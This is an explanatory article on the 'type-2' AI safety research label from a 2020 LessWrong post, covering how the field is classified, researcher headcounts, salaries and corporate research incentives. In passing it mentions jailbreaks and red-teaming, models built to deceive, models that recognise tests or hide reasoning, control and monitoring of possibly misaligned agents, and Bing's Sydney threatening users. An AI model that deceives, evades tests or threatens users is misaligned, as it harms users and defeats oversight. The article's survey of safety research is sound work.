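# Type-2 AI safety research and the practical incentives that draw researchers toward it

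## What "type-2" research means and where the label comes from

Type-2 AI safety research is applied, experimental work on making AI systems behave well enough, as long as they are not vastly more intelligent than humans. The label comes from *Classification of AI alignment research*, which a user writing as philip_b posted on 14 July 2020 on LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of the debate about the dangers of advanced AI. philip_b divided technical safety research into three numbered types, ranked the second type last, and suggested four practical reasons why people might choose it anyway.

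*Alignment*, one of the two terms the scheme depends on, means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. This is hard because engineers train a system against something they can measure, which is seldom exactly what they want. A system trained to maximise a company's profit may find cheaper ways to make the product. It may also find that misleading customers or pressuring officials raises profit, and the training doesn't distinguish between these methods.

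In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described *superintelligence* as "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a phrase that appears in the forum announcement *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*. philip_b used a much stricter definition, requiring AI to be much smarter and faster than humans and "almost omnipotent". This stricter definition makes type-2 a wider category than it first appears. An AI system that outdid every human scientist but remained far from omnipotent would be superintelligent for Bostrom and still a type-2 problem for philip_b.

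### The three clusters

philip_b called the types "fuzzy clusters" and gave each a one-sentence description and a list of examples.

Type-1 research aims to make people less confused about AI. Most of the examples are mathematical: AIXI, a formal model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power; agent foundations, the programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Michael Dennis's game theory; Tom Everitt's work on agents' incentives; and Vanessa Kosoy's "incomplete models". The examples also include Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as many separate services instead of a single agent.

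Type-2 research aims at "good enough" alignment for AI that is not superintelligent. philip_b described it as hackier and less theoretical, and thought it probably would not help with superintelligence. The examples cover most of what a machine-learning researcher would recognise as safety work, including keeping neural networks reliable when someone tampers with their inputs or when the inputs differ from the training data, experiments on learning human values, and "almost everything related to neural networks". philip_b also put most of the research at OpenAI and DeepMind in this category, but was unsure what exactly those companies were studying.

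Type-3 research tries to directly solve a problem that stands in the way of aligning both ordinary and superintelligent AI. Of philip_b's three examples, two were also listed under type-2: iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) and Kosoy's value learning protocols. philip_b was not sure about the third, Stuart Armstrong's research agenda, so none of the examples is both definitely type-3 and only type-3.

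In order of usefulness philip_b put type-1 first, type-3 second and type-2 last, mainly on the ground that superintelligent AI leaves no room for error and nobody yet understands the problem well enough to attack it head-on. One awkward fact stood against this ranking, and philip_b raised it: many people seemed to be doing type-2 research, and many of them had probably thought about the choice. That was some evidence that the ranking was wrong. But other things might explain the numbers:

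- Type-2 research is easier to get paid for.
- Its prerequisites are easier to learn, and the research itself is easier to do.
- Humans have a bias towards near-term thinking.
- Type-2 research seems less fringe to many people.

All of this is conjecture. The post gives each reason a single line, with no survey, salary figure or headcount to support it, and philip_b warned at the start that many things in the post were probably wrong. Confirming all four reasons would not settle much about how useful the research is, since all four could also be true of the most useful research.

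philip_b also had a feeling that the conversation had shifted over the previous three years or so. People interested in alignment were talking less about superintelligence, sudden leaps in capability and recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), and more about neural networks and gradual progress. philip_b still preferred the older way of thinking, but allowed that the newer one might be right, which was a reason to be slightly more enthusiastic about type-2.

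### What the work looks like

*Deconfusion* is MIRI's word for the product of type-1 research. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) explained it as becoming able to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". In his example, a ten-year-old, or a very good mathematician in 1700, could ask how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, subtract infinity from both sides, and get 8 = 0. It was hard to say which step was wrong because nobody had a clear idea of what infinity meant. Georg Cantor worked this out in the nineteenth century. Two collections are the same size if their members pair off one to one, so an endless list with eight more items is the same size as the original. Subtracting one infinity from another has no single answer, so the subtraction step is invalid. A twenty-year-old student can now learn this. Soares hoped to do the same for words like "optimization"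 and "aiming", which he admitted he could not yet explain without some nonsense.

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents, goals and decisions, is the best-known programme of this kind. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out its first agenda. Its problems include decision theory, realistic world-models, logical uncertainty, and "Vingean reflection", the problem of how an agent can trust a successor that reasons better than it does and whose choices it therefore cannot predict. MIRI came to treat many of these as parts of one subject, *embedded agency*. A textbook agent acts on its world from outside through a fixed channel, like a player at a chessboard, whereas a real AI system is part of the world it reasons about. It is smaller than that world, it has to reason about itself, and its parts may work against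 each other.

A good example of a type-1 question is how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has neither proved nor refuted, a problem called logical uncertainty. In standard probability theory, every logical truth has probability 1 and every logical falsehood has probability 0. A reasoner who gives a 10% chance to the claim that some far-off digit of pi is a 7 therefore violates the theory, whether or not the digit is a 7. Yet 10% is the sensible answer before anyone has done the calculation. MIRI's 2016 theory of logical induction sets such probabilities so that no feasible betting strategy can win unlimited money against them at limited risk. Soares thought the theory was an incomplete answer, but valued it as a hint about how AI systems might reason in the real world.

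Type-2 research typically starts with an existing system. For example, researchers might take a neural network that labels photographs correctly, measure how often it still does so when an opponent can alter every pixel by too little for a person to notice, and look for changes in training that raise that rate. Language models have a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its developer's instructions. Researchers collect jailbreaks, train the model to resist them, and count how many still work.

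philip_b placed under type-2 everything that goes by the name of *prosaic alignment*: alignment research on the assumption that developers will build advanced AI with roughly today's machine-learning methods. The researcher Paul Christiano made the case for it in November 2016. He put the chance of reaching human-level AI without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works at more than 10%, and thought that this possibility should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He was not thinking of weak systems. What worried him was that training by reward would one day produce AI more powerful than its owners or the authorities, and that nobody would have a way to make it act on its owners' wishes. To file all prosaic alignment under "non-superintelligent AI" is therefore to get its purpose wrong, whatever one thinks of its chances.

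Christiano's own IDA, one of philip_b's type-3 examples, has the same aim. A person works with several copies of an AI assistant to answer questions that neither the person nor the assistant could answer alone. Engineers train a new assistant to give the team's answers by itself, then repeat the process with that assistant. The person's intention might survive each round, or small errors might build up until the assistant pursues a different goal. This question has the same form for a modest assistant and a superhuman one, which is why philip_b could count IDA as type-3.

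### Where the clusters run together

Readers of the post immediately objected to the classification. One commenter suspected that philip_b had started from the conclusion that deconfusion mattered most, then grouped together whatever was "hacky" and short on theory without distinguishing much within the group. The same commenter thought the third cluster made little sense because most of it fell within the second. Another liked the clusters as a guide to what different agendas would actually achieve but doubted that they were natural ones, and expected researchers to object because the clusters conflict with what many of them think their work is for.

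The phrase "good enough" does not mark a clear boundary either. One reader objected that all alignment is good enough alignment, since outside idealised theory people only have more or less confidence in the system they have built. Another replied that there is a sharp difference between an AI system that is optimising for what humans value and one that is not. The first reader then pointed out that they were partly talking past each other. An AI system's aims may well be sharply right or wrong, but researchers' ability to get them right can still improve by degrees from one method to the next, and type-2 is a category of methods.

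A more serious fault is that the definition of type-2 joins two properties that need not go together. The first, "less theory-based", describes how people work, while the second, "probably won't help with the alignment of superintelligent AI", is a forecast of what the work will achieve. By 2018, for example, MIRI was pursuing deconfusion partly by building software on which its researchers could test their intuitions, and it was recruiting engineers to help. The work was experimental, but its purpose was still type-1. Soares was clear that the goal had not changed and that, like the old work, the new work was not an effort to improve robustness scores on current systems. Conversely, a mathematician can prove that a particular image classifier will tolerate a given amount of tampering, which is demanding theory but may have no bearing on superintelligence.

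The forecast is the weaker half of the definition. In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024) gave two reasons for not sorting research by its effects, though he was distinguishing alignment research from research that makes AI more capable. First, effects are hard to predict. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, has made models both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks. Second, researchers disagree about which effects are good because they disagree about how hard alignment is. The harder someone thinks it is, the more of the existing research they will regard as useless or harmful.

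Both reasons also count against philip_b's forecast. It seems better to keep only the descriptive half of the definition, so that type-2 research means experimental and engineering work on making present or near-future AI systems behave well enough. The definition should leave open whether this work also helps with superintelligence.

### Other scales, and where present-day work falls

The commenter who disliked the third cluster proposed replacing all three with a single scale, based on how much one needs to understand about the inside of an AI system to align it. MIRI's work on embedded agency is at one end, based on the view that one must understand everything about how the system works, at a mathematical level. Prosaic approaches are at the other end, where researchers treat the system as a black box that responds to incentives and try to build something safe out of it. The commenter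 added that neither end was more valuable.

Ngo classifies research along two axes. The first runs from research on how models behave on average to research on their worst misbehaviour, which may be very rare. The second runs from engineering, which tries to make things work, through behaviourist science, which studies what models do, to cognitivist science, which studies the internal processes that produce the behaviour. Ngo took the terms "behaviourist" and "cognitivist" from the history of psychology. He thinks the clearest examples of alignment research are both cognitivist and focused on the worst case, and he includes agent foundations among them.

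The table compares the three schemes. A dash means that the scheme does not classify that work. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained neural network. Scalable oversight seeks ways for people to judge AI work that they could not check unaided, and IDA is an early example. AI control is the design of safeguards that hold even if the AI is working against its users.

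| Line of work | philip_b's clusters | The commenter's scale | Ngo's axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Type-1 | Full understanding | Cognitivist, worst case |
| Kosoy's learning theory | All three | Full understanding | – |
| Comprehensive AI Services | Type-1 | Black box | – |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Type-2 (by implication) | Middle | Cognitivist, intermediate |
| IDA and scalable oversight | Types 2 and 3 (IDA) | Black box (IDA) | Behaviourist, intermediate |
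| RLHF | Type-2 (by implication) | – | Engineering, intermediate |
| Adversarial robustness | Type-2 | – | Engineering, worst case |
| AI control | – | – | Behaviourist, worst case |

The schemes agree about agent foundations and little else. Among today's large fields, interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, is the hardest to classify. It falls into type-2 only because philip_b put nearly all neural-network research there. Its method fits that label, since researchers run experiments on existing models, but its purpose is closer to that of deconfusion, and Ngo puts it in the same row as agent foundations. He expects the study of networks' internal representations to eventually yield principles general enough to cover very intelligent agents in unfamiliar situations, which is close to what MIRI wanted from mathematics.

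Learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can infer from data, is hard to classify for the opposite reason. Its subject is close to today's machine learning, but its method is close to that of agent foundations. philip_b accordingly split Kosoy's work, putting the incomplete models in type-1 and the value learning protocols in types 2 and 3. The commenter who proposed the single scale noted that Kosoy's tools include measure theory and category theory, which are unusual in hacky work. philip_b classed Comprehensive AI Services as deconfusion, while the commenter placed it near the black-box end of the scale.

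A reply to Ngo may contain the best version of the distinction philip_b was trying to draw, which it describes as one between fragile and robust methods. A fragile method works when failures are tolerable, because each failure shows what to fix, and one can keep fixing until the result is satisfactory. A robust method is needed when even one failure is too many. Testing a chatbot against jailbreaks and retraining it on the ones that succeed is fragile in this sense, which isn't a flaw as long as the failures do little harm.

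### The usual names

philip_b's numbering never caught on. The post drew 35 points and 25 comments, a modest response by LessWrong's standards, and other writers have since cut the field along similar lines under other names. In *Alignment research = conceptual alignment research + applied alignment research*, which a user writing as adamShimi posted in 2021, applied research is the experimental testing of ideas that conceptual research supplies. A commenter from MIRI could not tell which half MIRI's work belonged to. The dividing line in *A note about differential technological development* is whether many people can do the work in parallel, as they can when they observe how current models behave, or whether each step must wait for the one before, as in theory-building. Much modern alignment work sits somewhere in the middle on that scale.

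Research of roughly the kind philip_b called type-2 is now usually called "prosaic" or "empirical". *Can we safely automate alignment research*, for instance, uses "empirical alignment research" for the part that looks like normal science, in contrast to conceptual research, where people can do little to check a result except think about it. "Deconfusion" has kept its meaning, and *My overview of the AI alignment landscape* uses it for most of what MIRI's researchers do. A search for "type II AI safety" will also turn up *Error-Correction for AI Safety* (Aliman, Elands and colleagues, 2020), which uses the term for an unrelated subject, hypothetical machines that act deliberately and consciously.

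"Prosaic" and "empirical" have slightly different meanings. Prosaic researchers bet that developers will build advanced AI with today's methods, and a theorist who runs no experiments can make that bet. "Empirical" describes working by experiment, as MIRI's engineers did in 2018 while betting against today's methods. Counts of prosaic and empirical researchers can therefore differ even within the same group of people.

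## How many researchers do each kind of work

Roughly 2% of the people who work full-time on technical AI safety do foundational research, and most of the rest do type-2 research. philip_b gave four reasons for an imbalance of this kind but didn't say how large it was. Five years later, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) listed the organisations doing technical safety research and estimated how many people at each one worked on it.

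McAleese counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and its published research, then made what he called an "intuitive guess". His total for 2025 was 604 FTEs in 67 active organisations, compared with an estimate of about 300 in 2022. The curve he fitted to the years since 2010 grows by 21% a year. About 500 more FTEs worked on policy, governance and advocacy, which philip_b's types don't cover.

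Going by the rows of his table, four categories make up 82% of the technical total. The largest is a miscellaneous category with 190 FTEs, mostly doing experimental work on subjects such as scalable oversight, adversarial robustness and jailbreaks. Interpretability has 122 FTEs. Evaluations, which test what models can do and how they misbehave, have 100, all at the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. Another 82 work on the safety of large language models.

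### The foundational share

McAleese lists three active groups under agent foundations: Dovetail Research with 5 FTEs, CORAL with 2 and Orthogonal with 1. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has 4 more, under "theoretical AI safety research". ARC's theorists want mathematical explanations of a neural network that predict its outputs at least as accurately as running it on sample inputs would. Their subject is closer to today's machine learning than agent foundations is, but it seems fair to call their work type-1 because they are trying to work out what an explanation of a network would be. That makes 12 type-1 FTEs out of 604, or 2.0%.

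How far the share rises depends on which borderline groups one adds:

| Who counts as foundational | FTEs | Share of 604 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations groups | 8 | 1.3% |
| Also ARC | 12 | 2.0% |
| Also Timaeus, Simplex, ARIA and Steven Byrnes | 24 | 4.0% |
| Also the interdisciplinary and multi-agent groups | 45 | 7.5% |
| Also the rest of interpretability | 157 | 26% |

There is a reasonable case for counting the third row as type-1. Timaeus and Simplex study trained networks, but they start from mathematical theories of how structure forms inside them. ARIA, a British research agency, has one person working on provably safe AI, and Byrnes works alone on how the brain produces social instincts and whether an AI could have something similar. The case for the fourth row is weaker, although it includes Vincent Conitzer's group, which works on game theory, and philip_b put Michael Dennis's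 game theory in type-1.

The foundational share rises substantially only in the last row of the table, which adds the area that was hardest to classify. Someone who classifies this area by its purpose could say that a quarter of all researchers do foundational work, while someone who classifies it by its method would leave it in type-2. The remaining groups make up between 74% and 99% of researchers, depending on how many rows are counted as foundational. Some of these researchers do type-3 work, but nobody can say how many, because McAleese put scalable oversight in the miscellaneous category.

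### Errors in the headcount

The figures for the big AI companies are the least certain. McAleese gave Anthropic 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, or 85 in total. He included only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability, and said he might be missing many people who work on safety some of the time. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people.

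A newer count is much higher. Parmy Olson (2026) counted safety staff in March 2026 for the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson found about 373 people working full-time on safety at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Olson did not define "safety", and the total may well include people who moderate content or write policy. If we still use 373 in place of McAleese's 85, the field grows to 892 FTEs and the foundational share falls from 2.0% to 1.3%.

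The foundational share depends even more on the definition of safety work than on the accuracy of the guesses. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field's research agendas, estimates that more than 500 FTEs at AI companies work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, its term for adjusting a model after looking at its outputs, as in RLHF. This is one of the clearest examples of type-2 work. Adding 500 people to McAleese's total would lower the foundational share to 1.1%.

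Other errors push the share up. McAleese put each organisation in a single category, so theorists at mainly experimental organisations aren't counted as theorists. For example, McAleese put all 50 FTEs at the AI Security Institute under evaluations, but Arb Research says the institute has a programme of 5 to 10 FTEs that tries to prove that safety methods would work given unlimited resources. Google DeepMind, which McAleese put under miscellaneous, has a working group on causal incentives, and philip_b gave Tom Everitt's work on agents' incentives as an example of type-1 research.

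The headcount mostly omits theorists outside safety organisations. Its university groups are nearly all machine-learning groups, so it would not include a philosopher or mathematician who works on decision theory in an ordinary department. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, co-wrote one of the agent foundations papers in Arb Research's survey but has no row in McAleese's table. John Wentworth and Abram Demski, whom the survey names under several theoretical agendas, have no rows either.

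It is hard to say how many foundational researchers there are. AI Safety Tracker listed a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, held in Berkeley in August 2026, with more than 100 researchers expected. Some of them probably work on scalable oversight, which was also on the programme, and many may do theory only part of the time. If 100 people there were full-time foundational researchers, including McAleese's 12, the share would be 14%, which is probably too high.

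One reader noticed that McAleese always revised his totals for past years upwards, and suggested that his current total might be too low by 50 to 100%. Foundational researchers' share of the field would stay the same if the missing people resembled the ones he counted. If the true total were double his, foundational researchers would have to make up 18% of the missing people, nine times their share of those he counted, to reach even 10% of the field. This is possible, since theorists are easier to miss, but the large undercount at AI companies makes it less likely.

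### A check against published work

Publications can be counted without guessing at headcounts. Arb Research reviewed papers and forum posts from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025 and sorted the ones it kept into research agendas. Excluding a separate section on companies, there are 772 listings. Theory has 65 (8%), agent foundations has 10 (1.3%), interpretability has 202, and evaluations have 183. Red-teaming (attacking a model to see how it fails) is one of the agendas under evaluations and has 57 listings, nearly as many as all of theory.

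The 1.3% for agent foundations matches the figure from McAleese's headcount, though with numbers this small the match is partly luck. The 8% for theory is four times the 2% obtained by adding ARC to the agent foundations groups. Much of the gap comes from Arb Research's wider definition of theory, which includes 19 listings on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's openness to being corrected or shut down by people. A few of these are papers by cryptographers about hidden backdoors in machine-learning models. Theorists also publish much of their work as short forum posts, and each post counts as much as a paper that took ten people a year.

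These counts are biased. The surveyors admit that they mostly catch "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that one could already write a paper about, so they probably undercount theory. They also miss some type-2 work because companies keep some of their research private. The same paper can appear under several agendas.

Arb Research also estimated full-time equivalents (FTEs) for most agendas, usually as a wide range. The estimates for theory add up to 14 FTEs at the low end and 73 at the high end, excluding agent foundations, which has no estimate. All the agendas with estimates add up to about 1,640 and 3,370, so theory makes up 0.9% of the total at the low end and 2.2% at the high end. These totals overstate the number of people, because someone who works on three agendas may be counted three times. Theory's share of the field is still close to McAleese's figure.

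The type-3 share is a little easier to estimate from this survey. The section on using AI to help supervise or align other AI, which includes debate and other relatives of IDA, has 25 listings, or 3%.

A fuller headcount may replace all of these estimates. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes its author's part in estimating the staff and spending of every AI safety organisation just before a surge of funding in 2026. The notes omit the totals, which the author expected MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, to publish later in the year.

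### A falling share and a falling number

philip_b sensed in 2020 that the field's attention was moving towards neural networks. McAleese's table gives the year in which each organisation opened and, for three of them, the year in which its technical work ended, so one can work out roughly what the field looked like in earlier years. The foundational column below includes the agent foundations groups and ARC.

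| Year | Foundational FTEs | All technical FTEs | Foundational share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 56 | 18% |
| 2020 | 12 | 154 | 8% |
| 2023 | 22 | 522 | 4% |
| 2025 | 12 | 604 | 2% |

The number of foundational researchers nearly doubled between 2020 and 2023, as ARC, Dovetail and Orthogonal opened, but their share halved because everything else grew much faster. After 2023 their share kept falling, and their number fell too. The whole drop in number came from the end of MIRI's agent foundations team in 2024, which removed 10 FTEs.

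The early rows are rough. McAleese assumed that every organisation has always had its present size, so Google DeepMind contributes 30 FTEs in 2015, when its safety team was surely much smaller. A reader who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of work, and McAleese agreed that his estimate was too high. If the reader is right, and MIRI did have about 10 researchers then, a third of the field was doing foundational work. That share has therefore probably fallen more steeply than the table suggests, and the field has probably grown faster than 21% a year. But MIRI's figure of 10 is also a single guess covering more than two decades, and the table may be missing small groups that closed long ago.

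Arb Research's surveys are less useful for measuring the trend. They listed about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but the surveyors say they searched more thoroughly in 2025, and they also changed their categories. They estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year.

Between 2020 and 2025 the field gained about 450 FTEs, while foundational research had 12 FTEs in both years. Few theorists needed to switch to other work, since the end of MIRI's team accounts for all the recorded losses and new groups offset them. The balance shifted mostly because new people and organisations went into other kinds of work. If philip_b's four incentives explain the imbalance, they must have mainly influenced people choosing their first job in the field, and the funders and employers who decided which jobs would exist.

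## Pay, funding and what employers want

philip_b's first reason, that type-2 research is easier to get paid for, could mean that its jobs pay more or that there are more of them. Both are true in 2026, but the number of jobs seems to matter more. The highest salaries in AI safety come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and the alignment jobs they advertise are mostly type-2. Elsewhere, experimenters seem to earn about as much as theorists, who have far fewer employers to choose from.

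### What each kind of work pays

OpenAI's job advert *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (May 2026) gives a base salary of $250,000 to $445,000 a year, before equity and bonuses. The team builds systems that supervise AI agents, for instance by reviewing the code they write and monitoring what they do. OpenAI typically plans its projects to last three to six months. It wants people who have trained, evaluated or debugged large models and "see safety and usefulness as coupled goals".

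Other lab jobs pay as much or more. The salary in OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* starts at $295,000, and the company prefers candidates with at least four years of research engineering experience. An interpretability job at OpenAI, listed on the Effective Altruism opportunities board, pays up to $500,000. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), posted in March, offered $350,000 to $500,000. Anthropic conducts all interviews for the job in the programming language Python. It also prefers people who like quick collaborative projects to those who like long solo ones, so a mathematician who works alone on decision theory would be a poor fit.

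The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pays much less for similar work. Its advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, is for a team that studies whether tests of AI models remain reliable when the models can recognise a test or hide their reasoning. AISI expected to pay most hires £85,000 to £95,000, within a range of £65,000 to £145,000 across all levels of seniority. The government roughly doubles the base salary of £44,195 with a technical allowance to attract people with these skills. At $1.30 to the pound, the expected pay is about $110,000 to $124,000, less than half the bottom of OpenAI's range.

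Pay figures for theorists are harder to find because so few employers advertise theory jobs. One informal figure comes from the comments on Demski (2024), *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, in which Abram Demski, an agent foundations researcher, asked the public for donations. A commenter suggested adding a $10,000-a-month option and equated that amount with a full alignment researcher's salary.

| Who pays | Work | Pay per year |
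|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oversight of AI agents | $250,000–$445,000 plus equity |
| OpenAI | Safeguards against severe risks | $295,000–$445,000 plus equity |
| OpenAI, on the opportunities board | Interpretability | $295,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment experiments | $350,000–$500,000 plus equity |
| UK AISI | Reliability of tests and monitoring | £85,000–£95,000 expected |
| Private donors | Agent foundations | $120,000 (a commenter's figure) |

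The large gap in this table is between frontier labs and everyone else. A type-2 researcher at AISI earns about what the commenter thought a theorist should, so not every type-2 job pays a high salary. The labs probably pay so much because their safety teams need the same skills as their product teams. A company that paid safety researchers far less than its other engineers would struggle to keep them.

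On these figures, someone who chooses theory over a lab job still gives up at least $130,000 a year compared with the lowest-paid lab job in the table, and may give up several times that once equity is included.

### Whether there is a job at all

In 2024, MIRI eliminated its agent foundations team after its leaders became pessimistic that such research would produce significant results in time. When Demski wrote his post, he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet secured any funding. Discussions about the decision, and later applications for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

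Several people inside and outside MIRI had told Demski that he should continue roughly the same research, and he planned to. His main programme, "tiling agents", is about when an agent that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe, which is a version of the Vingean reflection problem in MIRI's first agenda. He also hoped to do more of his work in public, because secrecy at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out and, he thought, had slowed the research.

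To keep going, he set up an account on Patreon, a website where people pledge a monthly sum. He did not expect it to become his main income, although he would have preferred that to regularly justifying his work in grant applications. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level then available, apparently $50 a month, to make up a salary. He added a $500 level, and someone promptly took it. Twenty people at that level would have given him the $10,000 a month the reader had in mind.

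In the same year, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which used AI to help with safety research. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, soon announced that he would continue this work at Anthropic (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*). Leike was unusually well known, so his case is weak evidence of how easily an ordinary researcher would find another job, but he did have another large employer to go to. By McAleese's headcount, the three remaining agent foundations groups would have had to more than double in size to take in MIRI's team.

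Type-2 organisations outside the labs are also growing. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on subjects such as robustness and deception by AI systems, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had obtained over $30 million in commitments during 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the next year. That would add more than 15 researchers, compared with the 12 foundational researchers in McAleese's count.

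Demski kept doing theory without a salary, which also suggests that high pay elsewhere may have little effect on a committed theorist. The number of paid jobs matters more to people who have not yet committed, since few of them could afford to work unpaid.

### Why companies buy type-2 research

Companies have commercial reasons to prefer research that improves their current products. Delaney and colleagues collected papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, found 80 papers, and put each one in the category that fitted it best. They then asked how research in each category could benefit the company that paid for it:

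| Category | Papers | Share | What the company might gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | More helpful chatbots that give fewer offensive answers |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Better recruitment, and help with rules on explaining decisions |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Products that customers can use where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Evidence of safety for regulators and the public |
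| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Little soon, and possibly less capable agents |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | More reliable answers |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Little while present methods keep working |
| Unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) | 2 | 3% | Help with privacy law and dangerous knowledge |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Possible bad publicity and legal liability |
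| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Agents that cooperate, but unclear blame when they fail |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 | 0% | A way to use models that may be misaligned |

Agent foundations belongs to "safety by design", a broad category that also includes mathematical guarantees of safety and AI modelled closely on the human brain. The whole category accounts for only two papers. Work on model organisms of misalignment, by contrast, is experimental. Researchers deliberately build a model with a fault, such as a tendency to deceive, to study the fault and test remedies.

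Delaney and colleagues considered three corporate incentives: reputation, regulation and usefulness. A good reputation for safety can help a company attract customers and staff, and an embarrassing failure can drive both away. Microsoft had such a failure when its Bing chatbot adopted an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users. Regulation gives companies a reason to do research that helps them comply with the law, such as developing tests for dangerous capabilities. Usefulness is the most direct incentive. RLHF began as a safety technique, but it also made models more helpful and therefore easier to sell.

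These incentives also favour some methods over others within a single category. The human-feedback papers include work on RLHF, which companies can use immediately, and on debate and IDA, which may need years of further research. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the methods that would bring benefits sooner. If they were right, the incentives discourage type-1 research and also work on IDA, which is one of philip_b's type-3 examples.

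OpenAI's recruitment fits this account. In the job listing *Researcher, Alignment*, the company describes its alignment team as focusing on "risks that we can quantify". The team hiring for *Researcher, Alignment Science* publishes research and puts promising techniques into the models the company releases. The team hiring for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* uses real failures to train agents not to repeat them. All of this work starts from something a model does, and the company can use the results in its next model.

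Commercial incentives explain interpretability research less well. Customers hardly notice it, and its benefits for products are indirect, yet it accounts for almost a quarter of the papers. Delaney and colleagues suggested that the reason might be the history and values of Anthropic, which wrote most of the interpretability papers. They left companies' values out of their analysis of incentives, partly because it was unclear which research those values would favour. But if one company's interests could support a whole field, commercial incentives do not fully determine what companies study. A company whose founders cared as much about agent foundations might have funded research on that subject.

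The count also leaves out unpublished research, and companies have good reason to keep some robustness work private, since it could help attackers. The researchers arrived at the three incentives by their own reasoning, without budgets or interviews to show what managers considered. An incentive to do a kind of research also doesn't guarantee an incentive to do it well. For example, a company that designs its own safety tests may prefer tests its models will pass.

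### How the 2024 forecast turned out

Delaney and colleagues also forecast from these incentives that companies would have little more reason to study model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design. They expected somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. The labs' 2026 job adverts are a rough test of this forecast, since they show what the companies are willing to pay for.

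Delaney and colleagues' forecast about model organisms was wrong. They had expected fear of bad publicity and lawsuits to discourage such work, though they allowed for Anthropic doing it because its researchers pioneered the method. Anthropic does list model organisms among its alignment team's current topics. They had less reason to expect such work from OpenAI, but OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* describes a new team whose first task is to build persuasive demonstrations of how AI systems can go wrong. Delaney and colleagues may have underestimated how useful this work would become once companies were selling agents that act with little supervision.

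OpenAI and Anthropic did better on control and honesty. OpenAI already uses action monitoring on its coding agent, and Anthropic lists control as a research topic. Control had no papers in the earlier count, so it has grown quickly. OpenAI's alignment science team works on honesty, including research on what it calls model confessions.

Multi-agent safety is harder to judge. Anthropic mentions multi-agent experiments, but they are meant to test methods such as debate, which Delaney and colleagues counted as human feedback. Delaney and colleagues used the term multi-agent safety for work on harm from the interaction of separate systems, as when pricing algorithms collude or self-driving cars fail to cooperate and crash.

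The forecast about safety by design seems to have held, since every lab job in the salary table involves experiments or engineering on existing kinds of model. This part of the forecast matters most for type-1 research, and the reason behind it still applies. A company has little use for an alternative to its present methods while those methods keep producing better products.

### Public and charitable money for theory

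Some governments and charities pay for research that companies have no reason to buy. The largest recent example is the Alignment Project, an international fund led by UK AISI. It began in July 2025 with over £15m, and new partners brought the total to £27m, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Companies also contributed, including OpenAI, which gave £5.6m. So a company may help pay for outside research of a kind that it would not hire anyone to do.

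The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen of all applications. The funded projects were in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The number of applications shows that many researchers outside the usual safety organisations will work on alignment if someone pays them, but not how many good theoretical proposals went unfunded.

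The project is not purely a fund for type-1 research, as its three showcase grants make clear:

- Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues are applying mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to AI systems. One of their questions is how a system should behave if its designers can choose what it remembers and what it forgets. This is the most theoretical of the three.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. The idea is mathematical, but they will test it in large experiments.
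- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. This is mostly engineering, although it aims at safety by design.

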